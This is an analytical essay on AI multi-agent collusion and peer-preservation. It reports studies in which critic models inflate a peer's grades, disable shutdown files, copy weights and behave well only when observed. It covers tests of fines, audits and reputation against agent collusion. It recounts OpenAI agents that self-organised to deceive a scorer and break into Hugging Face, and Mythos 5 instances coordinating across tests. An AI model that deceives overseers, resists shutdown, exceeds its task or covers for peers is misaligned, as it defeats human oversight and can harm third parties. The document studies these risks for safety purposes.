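A model called the critic works for a fictional AI company, and doing its task properly will lead to the shutdown or deletion of another model, the peer. In one scenario, the critic grades 20 of the peer's answers, which are bad enough that accurate grades would put the peer below the threshold for shutdown. In another, the critic can also edit the file that controls the shutdown. In a third, the critic has to move recent files off a server that is about to close, and the peer's weights are too old to qualify. Nobody asks the critic to protect the peer, but it learns how the two have worked together, for instance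 from a record that gives the peer a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

All eight models protected the peer by inflating its marks, disabling the shutdown, copying its weights to another server, or behaving properly only when they thought someone was watching. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) gives the most extreme figures from an early version of the work. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse the task openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the peer deserved an appeal.

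Models protected peers more strongly after past cooperation, but they also protected peers with bad records. Knowing of a peer also made Gemini 3 Pro more likely to disable its own shutdown mechanism, which it did in 31 per cent of trials, compared with 1 per cent when it did not know of one. Rundong Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* found a similar increase for GPT-4o, from 1 to 43 per cent. The behaviour is not universal, however, because full compliance was also among the patterns Yang found in the four models tested.

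The scenarios give the critic an unusually strong cue. It reads that a colleague is highly trusted and then has to decide the colleague's fate, which resembles the setup of many stories. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team does not know the cause. Possible causes include role-playing, patterns in the training data, and safety training that taught models too broad an idea of harm.

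The penalty is also severe. An honest critic here ends the peer's existence, whereas a honeybee worker eats the egg but leaves the worker who laid it unharmed. Models might report a peer more readily if the only consequence were that its work was discarded. An experiment could test this by keeping the offence the same and varying the penalty.

Models do not always protect their peers. The copies of Claude with three conflicting target languages locked one another out, and in the management test most models threatened a subordinate that refused to work. In those cases the other agent obstructed the model's own task, whereas the critic loses nothing by letting a failing peer survive.

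### People get the same protection

A separate group of researchers repeated the main experiments with five of the models, running each combination of model, scenario and peer record about 50 times. In most scenarios, models again protected a peer more often when it had a better record of cooperation. The protection rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original ones, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team's results for Gemini 3 Flash also shifted when they reran it with the same setup, possibly because Google had changed the model.

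In the replication, the researchers also ran a version that kept the record of past work the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested this way, people and AI systems received about the same protection.

The critic inflated an employee's marks as readily as an AI system's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems side with one another against humans. It seems to be reluctant to harm a colleague, or to be playing the part of a loyal one. But with 50 runs on each side and rates near one half, chance could hide a difference of nearly 20 percentage points. The test also set a peer's interests against a task, and did not make the critic choose between a person and an AI system.

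Even when the behaviour is impartial, it is a problem because an inflated report still misleads the principal. In the transcripts from two Kimi models, the critics usually noted that they were departing from their instructions and explained why.

Other results from the replication suggest that the measured rates combine several effects. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, smaller models generally showed more protective behaviour than larger ones. But the smallest often failed to read the record of its relationship with the peer until the researchers added a reminder, and a model that moves the wrong file may just be careless. More reasoning increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2. In OLMo, a small open model, total rates hardly changed between successive stages of training, but the model copied weights less often and more often behaved well only when observed, so tracking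 only the copying would have made training appear to be solving the problem.

The reported differences in protection depend mainly on the peer's past behavior. It remains unclear whether models protect peers from their own family more strongly than peers from other families. Protection probably does extend to AI peers from other developers, since models also protected human employees.

### Choosing a checker from another family

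Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a model from a different family has some support. Such a monitor is less likely to misbehave in response to the same trigger, shares fewer mistakes with the agents than a copy would, and does not favor them by the few points that judges give models from their own family.

Choosing a worse checker can easily erase these gains. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five families by majority vote, which reduced self-preference without removing it and left accuracy the same or better. The improvement came mostly from including good judges and less from the variety of families. The twelve judges' accuracy on code ranged from 46 to 97 per cent, so replacing a strong judge from the same family with a weak one from another would usually be a mistake. If two checkers are about equally good, the one from a different family is the better choice. Claude Sonnet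 4.5, for example, was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 and would not repeat all of GPT-5's misreadings.

A different family does much less to solve the problem of willingness. Suppose that a checker notices 60 per cent of offences and reports half of those it notices, so that it reports 30 per cent overall. If three such checkers act independently, at least one reports an offence with probability

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

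Now suppose that all three are willing to report in the same half of cases, because they all protect a peer that has been helpful. At least one of them notices the offence 94 per cent of the time, but the chance of a report is only

0.5 × (1 − 0.4³) ≈ 0.47

and no number of extra checkers could raise it above 0.5. Adding families improves the chance that someone notices, but it helps with reporting only if the families differ in when they are willing to report.

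Models do seem to differ in their willingness to report a peer, which is the most promising advantage of a mixed group for mutual checking. Someone assembling one could test candidate checkers and choose those that comply, whichever developer made them. A model that refuses openly, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, is also safer in this role than one that quietly alters the marks, because the operator learns that the check has not taken place.

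A checker's history with the other agents may matter as much as its model family. Agents were more protective of peers the more they had cooperated with them, so one that has worked alongside the others for days is a poor choice to check them. A fresh instance with no record of working with them would avoid that increase, even if it ran on the same model. It might still protect them somewhat, just as critics protected even peers they had no reason to like.

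## Rules and institutions that could restrain members of a collective

One way to restrain the members of a group is to choose checkers that are willing to report misbehavior. Another is to use penalties, reputations or rewards to change what members gain or lose by misbehaving.

Worker policing in a beehive serves only the colony, but the agents in an AI collective work for people. Policing among the agents can help the group act as one by stopping members from shirking or pursuing their own goals. It can also protect the people they work for by stopping members from colluding against them.

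These purposes conflict in a price-fixing cartel. Idowu and colleagues list strong internal monitoring, credible punishment and weak outside monitoring among the conditions for stable collusion. Effective internal policing can therefore make a group more dangerous, depending on who writes the rules and who receives the reports.

| Mechanism | How it can hold a group together | How it can protect principals |
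|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and penalties | Members punish those who let the group down | An overseer punishes members that collude |
| Reputation | Members avoid partners that broke agreements | A platform excludes agents with a record of misconduct |
| A leader or arbiter | One agent divides the work and settles disputes | People have one place from which to watch and stop the group |
| Turnover | Better members replace poor ones | Partnerships end before members learn to collude |
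| Mixing models | The group gains skills | Members may find it harder to reach a silent understanding |

Idowu and colleagues catalogue the methods people use against collusion and propose an AI counterpart for each. Their work is conceptual, but other researchers have tested a few of the counterparts.

### Fines in a simulated market

Monitoring and penalties have the best experimental support. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested them in a Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two goods. They saw past quantities, prices and profits, and kept notes from round to round. Firms in this market collude by each concentrating on one good and leaving the other to its rival, so that both come close to having a monopoly.

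The researchers measured how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each good, and compared the results with what theory predicts for competing firms. They converted the results into a score from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). Of the six pairs tested, three consisted of copies of the same model and three combined models from different developers. Each pair played 15 runs under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

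The first regime had no rules, and the second had a written ban on collusion in the prompt. Under the third, a public file set out the rules, the penalties and the ways to return to good standing. A program that used no language model looked for signs of collusion in the public market data. A second program could apply only the penalties in the file, which began with a warning and rose through fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit to temporary exclusion from the market. A firm could earn credits against its fines by returning to competition. Every round, the agents read a notice about their status and how to improve it.

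| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average score, copies of one model | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Average score, two different models | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

Enforcement lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules, and the score fell for all six pairs. The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

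The fines follow a simple condition. Collusion stops paying when

pS ≥ Δπ

where Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, p the probability that the evidence leads to a penalty, and S the expected loss from that penalty. If colluding brings in an extra 100 and leads to a penalty one time in four, the penalty has to cost at least 400. A cartel faces the same condition when it tries to discipline its own members, with Δπ as the gain from undercutting.

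However, the improvement partly reflects how collusion was measured. The program that triggered the fines looked mainly at specialisation and dominance, which also make up the collusion score. An agent could lower its score by spreading production over both goods, and the notices gave guidance on how to recover. How much customers gained is less clear. Total profits fell by 16 per cent, but the fines account for part of that fall. The main comparison also had no group that received the notices without the fines, so the agents may have been responding partly to clearer instructions.

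The threat of a penalty was also not enough alone. The programs had to issue a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs, and they imposed 427 fines in all. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested only two firms at a time, and they acknowledge that agents could learn to stay just below fixed thresholds.

Penalties have also worked on simpler programs. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning sellers lost points for pricing above the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero.

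Proving an agreement is harder in a uniform group, because copies of the same model act alike even when they have agreed on nothing. A rule against divided markets largely avoids this problem, since it applies whatever caused the division. It may punish agents that never meant to collude, but customers pay monopoly prices whether or not the collusion was intended.

### Rewarding the first to confess

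Competition authorities also rely on confessions. The first member of a cartel to report it typically escapes punishment, and those that report later get smaller reductions. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

Idowu and colleagues suggest offering AI agents the same deal, or paying some agents a bounty for reporting others. The main dangers are that agents will accuse innocent rivals, punish those who confess, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the reward. An agent may also have learned to keep prices high without representing this as collusion, and so have nothing to confess.

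Leniency may also work poorly among copies of the same model. It works by putting cartel members in a prisoner's dilemma, where each fears that another will confess first. But most of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma once they learned that the other player was similar enough. If copies expect one another to reason alike, they may all stay silent. Leniency would then be least reliable in uniform groups, which Idowu and colleagues expect to be most prone to tacit collusion.

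### Auditing a team that is supposed to cooperate

An auditor of a team has to pick out members who help one another at the team's expense. Cooperation is not suspicious in itself in a team, as it is between sellers in a market who are supposed to compete, because team members are supposed to work together.

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built a method for this using three kinds of task: scheduling hospital patients and supplies, dividing up software jobs, and arranging meetings. Each task has an exact formula for the team's reward and for each agent's share of it. The auditor can therefore calculate an agent's *regret*, which is how much more the agent could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. If r_i is agent i's reward, x_i its choice and x_−i the choices of the others, its regret is

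δ_i = max r_i(x_i′, x_−i) − r_i(x_i, x_−i)

where the maximum is over every choice x_i′ open to the agent. The auditor then subtracts the average regret of the suspected colluders from that of the other members. If the suspects each missed out on 2 points and the others on 5, the suspects have an advantage of 3. A language model also reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel, without suggesting that they misuse it, and compared the results with those of teams that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose with 11 of the 19 models tested, which the researchers call unprompted collusion. When they told the pair to maximise its joint reward, the advantage rose with 15 models.

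A rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the private channel has an effect. If it had none, each model would still have about an even chance of showing some rise, and 11 or more would do so 32 per cent of the time. Fifteen or more would do so 1 per cent of the time. The researchers' example of unprompted collusion also looks innocent. In that message, one agent says that it will take a job that suits its skills and suggests that its partner choose another so that they don't duplicate work. A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate this benefit from the effect of secrecy.

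The method more convincingly shows that an auditor needs to look at both messages and actions. Some pairs planned in their messages to collude but did not carry out the plan. Others gained an advantage without writing anything suspicious. Among the uninstructed pairs, the collusion rating rose by a point or more for only 2 of the 19 models.

Colluders' most reliable tactic for influencing the rest of the team was to present a poor choice as being in the other agent's interest. Claiming authority or trading favours sometimes backfired, because the colluders then went after the same job and collided. Monitoring the private channel and checking agents' claims before others acted on them both significantly reduced collusion in the researchers' tests.

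The audit assumes that the auditor knows which agents to suspect. A team of 20 has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, and testing them all would produce many false alarms. Most of the teams ran on a single model, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether mixed teams collude less.

### Reputation and lasting identity

Fines matter little to an agent that will not exist in the next round. A platform could instead keep a trust score for each agent and use it to decide who gets valuable work. Idowu and colleagues propose three degrees of exclusion for offenders: restriction to low-value transactions with closer monitoring, a temporary ban, and a permanent ban. Both proposals depend on identifying each agent. A developer could alter a model with a bad record by 1 per cent and release it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues leave open how much a model must change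 before it counts as a new one.

The effect of a score also depends on whether it belongs to the instance, the model or the operator. An instance usually ends with its job, so a bad score would hardly affect it. A model's score lasts longer, but one instance's offence would count against everyone who uses that model, including customers whose agents behaved well. The operator who set the agent up seems the best choice, because an operator persists, can pay a fine and has some control over what its agents do.

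Lasting names also help colluders remember who kept to an agreement. For that reason, Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents temporary names, which seems to contradict the proposal for trust scores. A platform could do both by keeping permanent identities in its own records and showing the agents only temporary ones. This would fail if agents could recognise one another by their prices or writing style.

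### What a leader saves and what it risks

Appointing a lead agent helped some of the teams in *Worse Together*, and one reason may be that it saves communication. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, offer a simple way to estimate the saving. Suppose that each link between two agents takes up a fraction c of each one's time. If all n agents in a group talk to one another, each spends c(n − 1) of its time on coordination. If communication runs through a tree of leaders, there are only n − 1 links in total, and the average falls to

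2c(n − 1)/n

The groups of two spent 12 per cent of their working time on coordination, so c is about 0.12. With that value, the first formula gives 96 per cent for nine agents and the second gives 21 per cent. The groups of nine spent 30 per cent, so they behaved much more like a hierarchy.

A leader makes a group easier to supervise only if the leader is trustworthy. In the hospital task, Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to favour their own coalition without lowering the overall result. When the coalition included the agent that distributed supplies, its members fell 0.02 to 0.08 short of their best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coalitions without that agent fell 0.20 to 0.32 short. The hospital's total performance stayed close to normal in both cases, so a manager who looked only at the total would not have noticed the favouritism.

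Nakamura and colleagues recommend stricter access controls or independent checks for agents in such positions. Idowu and colleagues apply the same idea to people, recommending that whoever tunes the agents for performance should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion.

### Replacing members and mixing models

Newcomers can disrupt a settled arrangement. Idowu and colleagues cite the French mobile phone market, where three operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012 and forced them to compete. For AI, they propose adding new agents, shuffling groups and rotating overseers.

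Replacing agents with fresh copies can only remove what the agents have learned together. A fresh copy has no history of favours with the other agents, but it has the same pricing habits as the copy it replaced, because those come from training. It may also learn the old arrangement from shared notes or past messages. An operator could delete these, but the group would lose its accumulated know-how.

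In principle, mixing models covers the gap because it changes what members bring from training. Idowu and colleagues recommend it, citing pricing experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but in those experiments two similar language models colluded almost as much as two copies of the same model. In the Cournot markets, enforcement reduced collusion but mixing models did not. On this evidence, an operator who wants to prevent collusion should work on enforcement before mixing models.

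### Training a group on a common reward

Policing penalizes members for acting on their separate interests, while shared reward removes those interests, at least during training. In terms of the Price equation, giving every member the same reward removes selection within the group, as complete policing does.

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a model with 120 billion parameters, to work in groups. An agent acting as chief executive hires up to eight specialists, and they coordinate through a message board and shared files. For most tasks, training compares the total reward of 16 attempts. Apart from small adjustments, such as penalties for faulty tool calls, it then reinforces or discourages everything a group's members wrote by the same amount, without working out which member deserved the credit. A time limit, which grew from two hours to just over five, gave the groups a reason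 to work in parallel.

However, all the agents run on the same weights, so there would be no selection within the group even without a shared reward. Testing whether a shared reward can keep a group of different models cohesive would require training a mixed group with one.

Over 200 training steps, average scores on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. The next table shows how the trained model's results changed with the number of specialists it could hire. In the last column, a single agent had to write as much text as the group of eight specialists before submitting an answer.

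| Score (%) | Alone | Two specialists | Four specialists | Eight specialists | Alone, with as much text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8 | 43.7 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 30.3 | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 56.0 |
| Computer tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |

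With eight specialists, the model beat its own solo score on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. Most of the gain came from doing more computation. On the benchmarks where the group did better, a single agent that wrote as much recovered about four-fifths of the gain. Eight separate agents with a selector came within a point of the group on average. The group's main advantage was speed, as it needed about a third of the single agent's estimated time. Two other models, which had not learned to work in this arrangement, usually scored lower as a group of nine than alone.

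Training also changed how members treated one another. A specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in nearly 60 per cent of groups, up from 10 per cent before training. Someone reviewed another member's work in 67 per cent of groups, up from 40 per cent. The chief executives also began to appoint lead engineers, who did much of the building themselves and became the team's main source of information.

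Training with a common reward did not make the model more cooperative in general. In a public goods game, its agents contributed 81 per cent of their points at step 100 of training, 31 per cent at step 150 and about half at the end. With a punishment stage, they contributed 94 to 97 per cent throughout. In a stag hunt, players could play safe for a guaranteed smaller reward or take a risk that earned the highest reward if at least six of the eight took it. The share that took the risk fell from 98 to 56 per cent, mostly because agents doubted that enough others would join. The common reward during training therefore did not replace enforcement in games where the players' rewards differed.

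### More review inside, fewer reports outside

Zarov and colleagues also put groups in three situations where an agent could take part in something harmful, refuse, or report it to people outside.

| Situation | Agents that took part | Reported at step 50 | Reported at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group could take control from a human committee | None | All runs | At most 7% of runs |
| An employer wants engineers to sign a false safety report | At most 1% | 68% of engineers | 53% of engineers |
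| Other agents press for a cyberattack to pass a test | None | 77% of runs | No runs |

The agents kept refusing, but in two of the three situations they almost stopped telling anyone. In the third, which involved a false safety report, reporting fell to about 37 per cent and then recovered, and the difference between the first and last figures could be due to chance. The agents had usually noticed the problem. Up to step 180, at least one agent considered alerting the people in charge in at least 97 per cent of the cyberattack runs.

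During the same training, members checked one another's work more and reported to outsiders less. Zarov and colleagues suggest this happened because checking raised the group's reward while reporting earned it nothing, but they have not shown that this explanation is correct. They did not train a comparison model on the same tasks as a single agent, so the decline in reporting might come from this sort of training in general rather than from the shared reward. Each figure also rests on only 30 runs. If the explanation is right, rewarding agents for reporting is a fairly clear remedy, and the team plans to try it.

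Zarov and colleagues also warn that more capable groups may have a reason to seize resources, because a group's performance can improve with its size. Long-term objectives may also give these groups a reason to keep themselves running, which could make them hard to shut down. In the researchers' tests, 2,400 agents had the chance to take control from people, and none did. Zarov and colleagues still plan to release the model's weights because they think letting more outside researchers study such groups does more good than harm.

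### Who would enforce rules among rivals

A single developer can train its agents on a common reward and read all their messages. Rival developers are unlikely to allow either, so rules for a collective of their agents have to work without shared training or full access to messages.

The system that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested has some features that suit collectives whose agents belong to competing companies. It uses only public market data and needs no access to an agent's weights or private messages. Each version of the rules has a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so competitors could verify that the same rules apply to all of them. But the researchers ran the market, so they could deduct fines from a firm's profits without anyone's permission. The owner of an online marketplace has similar power over the agents that trade there, but nobody has it when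 agents from two companies deal with each other directly.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point to further obstacles when agents belong to different organisations. There may be no authority that all the organisations trust, and privacy law may prevent them from pooling their records. Some misconduct is visible only in the combined records, for example when several agents each reveal a harmless fact and the facts together disclose a secret. Idowu and colleagues note that even after an overseer finds an offence, it may be unclear whether to hold the model's developer, the company that adapted it or the platform responsible. Countries that enforce such rules lightly might also attract business from stricter ones.

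If no outsider can enforce the rules, the agents might enforce them themselves. Lai and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolving AI Collectives to Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* that diverse communities of AI systems could regulate themselves. In a sample conversation, one participant warns that powerful AI might try to "improve" people by removing suffering and fragility, and another agrees and develops the point. Models can evidently reinforce a good norm when they talk to each other, but neither participant had anything to gain by breaking this one.

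Later experiments give self-regulation mixed support. In a fishing game, Avalon's agents kept their catches close to the stated sustainable quota, never exhausted the stock, and never reported one another to the authority available for that purpose. In another game, eight crew members had too little air, and two had to leave to save the rest. The crews often drew lots, though nothing forced the losers to leave. Enough agents left in time in all of the first 270 runs, but in 2 of the last 30, most of those chosen stayed, no one else volunteered, and the air ran out.

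These were all copies of one model, so they do not test the claim about diversity. The closest thing to a test is Emergence AI's first mixed town, where rules and votes did not prevent theft and arson. In Shen and colleagues' teams, the well-behaved agents did not correct the others either. A diverse community might still regulate itself if its members could impose real penalties. Adding a punishment stage to a public goods game between different developers' models would be an easy way to test this.

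## Observed deployments: when many agents acted together

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated the attack using rules for working together that they had made themselves and that no outsider enforced. An OpenAI technical report reconstructs the events. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on the agents' messages and written reasoning, which three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, examined during six days at OpenAI.

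### How isolated agents found one another

OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. It meant to keep the agents apart. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw offered no way in. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

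Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. Many explored a server that supplied them all with software packages, and found that they could leave messages on it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. They made up at most 6 per cent of the population if there were 20,000 agents or more. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. The agents on the board were therefore the ones most inclined to misbehave, and the rest might have acted differently.

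The agents on the board wanted a trick that would let them all pass. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer, although OpenAI had set up no such check and they could have just submitted the answers. They got the idea of a transcript check from a published paper about the test, so agents running other models might well have made the same mistake.

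This search led the agents to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find details of the scorer. After one agent found a way in early on 11 July, others quickly joined. About 700 agents took part in all, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. They ran their own commands inside Hugging Face's data-processing system, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories.

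Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

### Division of labour, sacrifice and discord

Before the attack, an agent with an unusually large computing budget became the main organiser. It had taken over the notes of another agent with the same task, and while active it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this organiser.

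The agents kept inventing ways to organise themselves. They set up personal mailboxes when the main board became too crowded. Two agents seem to have had this idea independently within about five hours. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. METR believes the group reached results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran, but it could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

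Some of those results came from agents that risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something. This resembles the self-sacrifice in Shulman's superorganisms. But the organisers often recruited agents that had little time left, or that believed they had already ruined their chances by seeing the correct answer. These agents had almost nothing to lose, so C in Hamilton's rule was close to zero, and even a slight regard for the others would have been enough to make the risk worthwhile.

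Agents with more at stake hesitated. One promised to run a risky experiment, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently gave in after another agent urged it to keep its word. The agent that had first proposed a different experiment withdrew its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

The agents also came into conflict. They overwrote one another's files and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. Another found that its files had been changed and suspected a reckless or malicious agent.

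Sometimes the agents restrained one another. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied. But the agents had developed their vetoes mainly to protect shared files and equipment, and they almost never used ethical objections to stop the attack itself.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR describes one that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. Some thought reporting was not their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others took their concerns to the board instead. The groups that Zarov and colleagues trained showed a similar pattern.

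### Nearly one model

About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The other 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The group was technically mixed, but OpenAI made both models and nearly all the attackers ran on one of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol's agents may have been less ready to join the attack than the internal model's. OpenAI used a simple search to find 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board, and 122 of them, or 10 per cent, came from GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model supplied 5 per cent of about 700 attackers, roughly 30 per cent of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with roughly 60 per cent of the internal model's. These figures are rough, and the gap could also arise if the two models' agents were active at different times.

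Agents running on different models still cooperated. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used login credentials from the board and repeated an attack that another agent had developed. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a third OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. One model's agents can evidently build on the work of another's without contact between them.

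However, similarity may have made communication easier. The first request for help on the main board was a string of abbreviations that an outsider would have struggled to understand, yet other agents quickly began to reply. METR suggests that the agents understood such messages because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. A mixed group might have needed longer explanations, although models from different developers can also read abbreviations.

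### Why the agents helped one another

Each agent had its own score, but their interests were aligned. A general trick would help them all, and one agent's success did not reduce another's.

METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
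| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, including in return for help | 21 |

Most agents apparently joined because they thought it would help them pass the test. But METR had no time to check the labels in detail, and its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case it played down an agent's deceptive description of a malicious code change. An analysis by another developer's model would have been a useful check.

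Parallel interests explain why agents would want to cooperate, and training probably explains why they thought of building a message board. OpenAI trains its leading models to delegate work to subagents through an official messaging tool, and believes that some learned from this to look for other agents even when the tool was absent. In May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note on the package server asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply.

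The same history gives the best evidence that shared weights mattered. The agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, which erased the messages. By the evening of 8 July the agents had set up two new boards, and the agent that set up the second did not know about the first. OpenAI had trained the internal model while the original board existed, so its instances may have carried the habit in their weights, where deleting the messages would not have removed it. But the new agents also had the same impossible tasks and a similar server, so they might have come up with the idea without it.

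Training as subagents could also explain why agents obeyed strangers. One agent considering a sacrifice reasoned that it "should obey" the collective, and about a quarter of those in the table cited an assignment or a division of labour. A researcher told METR that the agents' training in collaboration might be responsible, but METR did not investigate the training. Testing this would require putting a version of the model without this training in the same situation. Anderson thinks the answer matters because deference learned from one kind of training is less worrying than a general habit of joining forces to get results.

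Agents may also have helped because they expected help in return, as a reader suggests in a comment on the essay *When Models Identify as a Swarm*. One agent reasoned that assisting a peer might free someone to find a method that everyone could use, and METR found a few explicit trades, including two agents that agreed to look after each other's files. But most sharing involved no trade, and some agents passed on their knowledge just before their runs ended, when nobody could help them in return. METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. Agents that expected the rest to reason as they did would have had a motive to contribute, as in the similarity experiments, though they may simply have liked being useful.

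The essay proposes that the agents came to see themselves as parts of a swarm. It builds on *The Artificial Self*, in which Douglas and colleagues found that a language model can identify with its weights, its current instance or some other unit, and that this choice shifts easily with context and affects the model's behaviour. An agent that reads messages addressed to a swarm might start to see itself as a member and write in the same way, spreading the idea to others. It would then defer to the group and copy other agents.

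Some agents used the word "swarm", but others wrote of "peers" or "the collective", and the essay gives no count of each term. In its examples, agents that were planning to contact others, or had just discovered them, used more neutral language. Cooperation therefore seems to have started without a swarm identity, though such an identity could have strengthened it later. Another commenter guesses that the idea of a swarm may have come from discussion of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or of bot swarms on social media. Researchers with the full transcripts could check whether agents that used swarm language later made more sacrifices than the others.

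The evidence is strongest for parallel interests. Training probably also made the agents quicker to contact one another and follow assignments, and expected repayment explains some of the help they gave. Swarm identity has the least support, because the agents' words alone do not show that it changed what any of them did.

### Missing safeguards and long runs

OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol also had reduced safeguards, and neither model had the standard instructions that OpenAI gives its coding agents. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models break into systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, using the software and instructions from its products cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI was responsible for the incident and reported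 this figure itself, but if the figure is even roughly right, the software and instructions mattered far more than one would guess from knowing only which model the agents shared.

The agents' persistence and long running times also contributed. OpenAI had trained the internal model not to give up, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. Some agents ran for days. Copies of the same model might never have found one another if OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks or limited the agents to an hour.

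People also missed chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the server as a message board and advised that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several such signs. The incident therefore offers little evidence about how such a group of agents would fare against an overseer who was watching and willing to stop it.

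### Agents that met across separate tests

On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Anderson, an instance tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project by pressuring its maintainer. Like OpenAI's agents, instances of Mythos 5 also found one another. They coordinated with agents in other test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other agents had created.

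Models from two developers have shown similar behaviour, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's training is less likely to be the whole explanation. However, Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way to OpenAI, and considers the Mythos 5 case less serious. Both incidents also happened during hacking tests, where looking for unintended routes is close to the task itself.

A group of copies can also do coordinated harm without choosing to. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Claude for a spying campaign. Anderson writes that the hackers had Claude break the operation into tasks that looked harmless and hand them to other Claude subagents. The hackers supplied the common purpose, so the subagents did not need any loyalty to one another. The hackers could have spread the same tasks over several developers' models, which might have made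 the pattern harder for any one company to notice.

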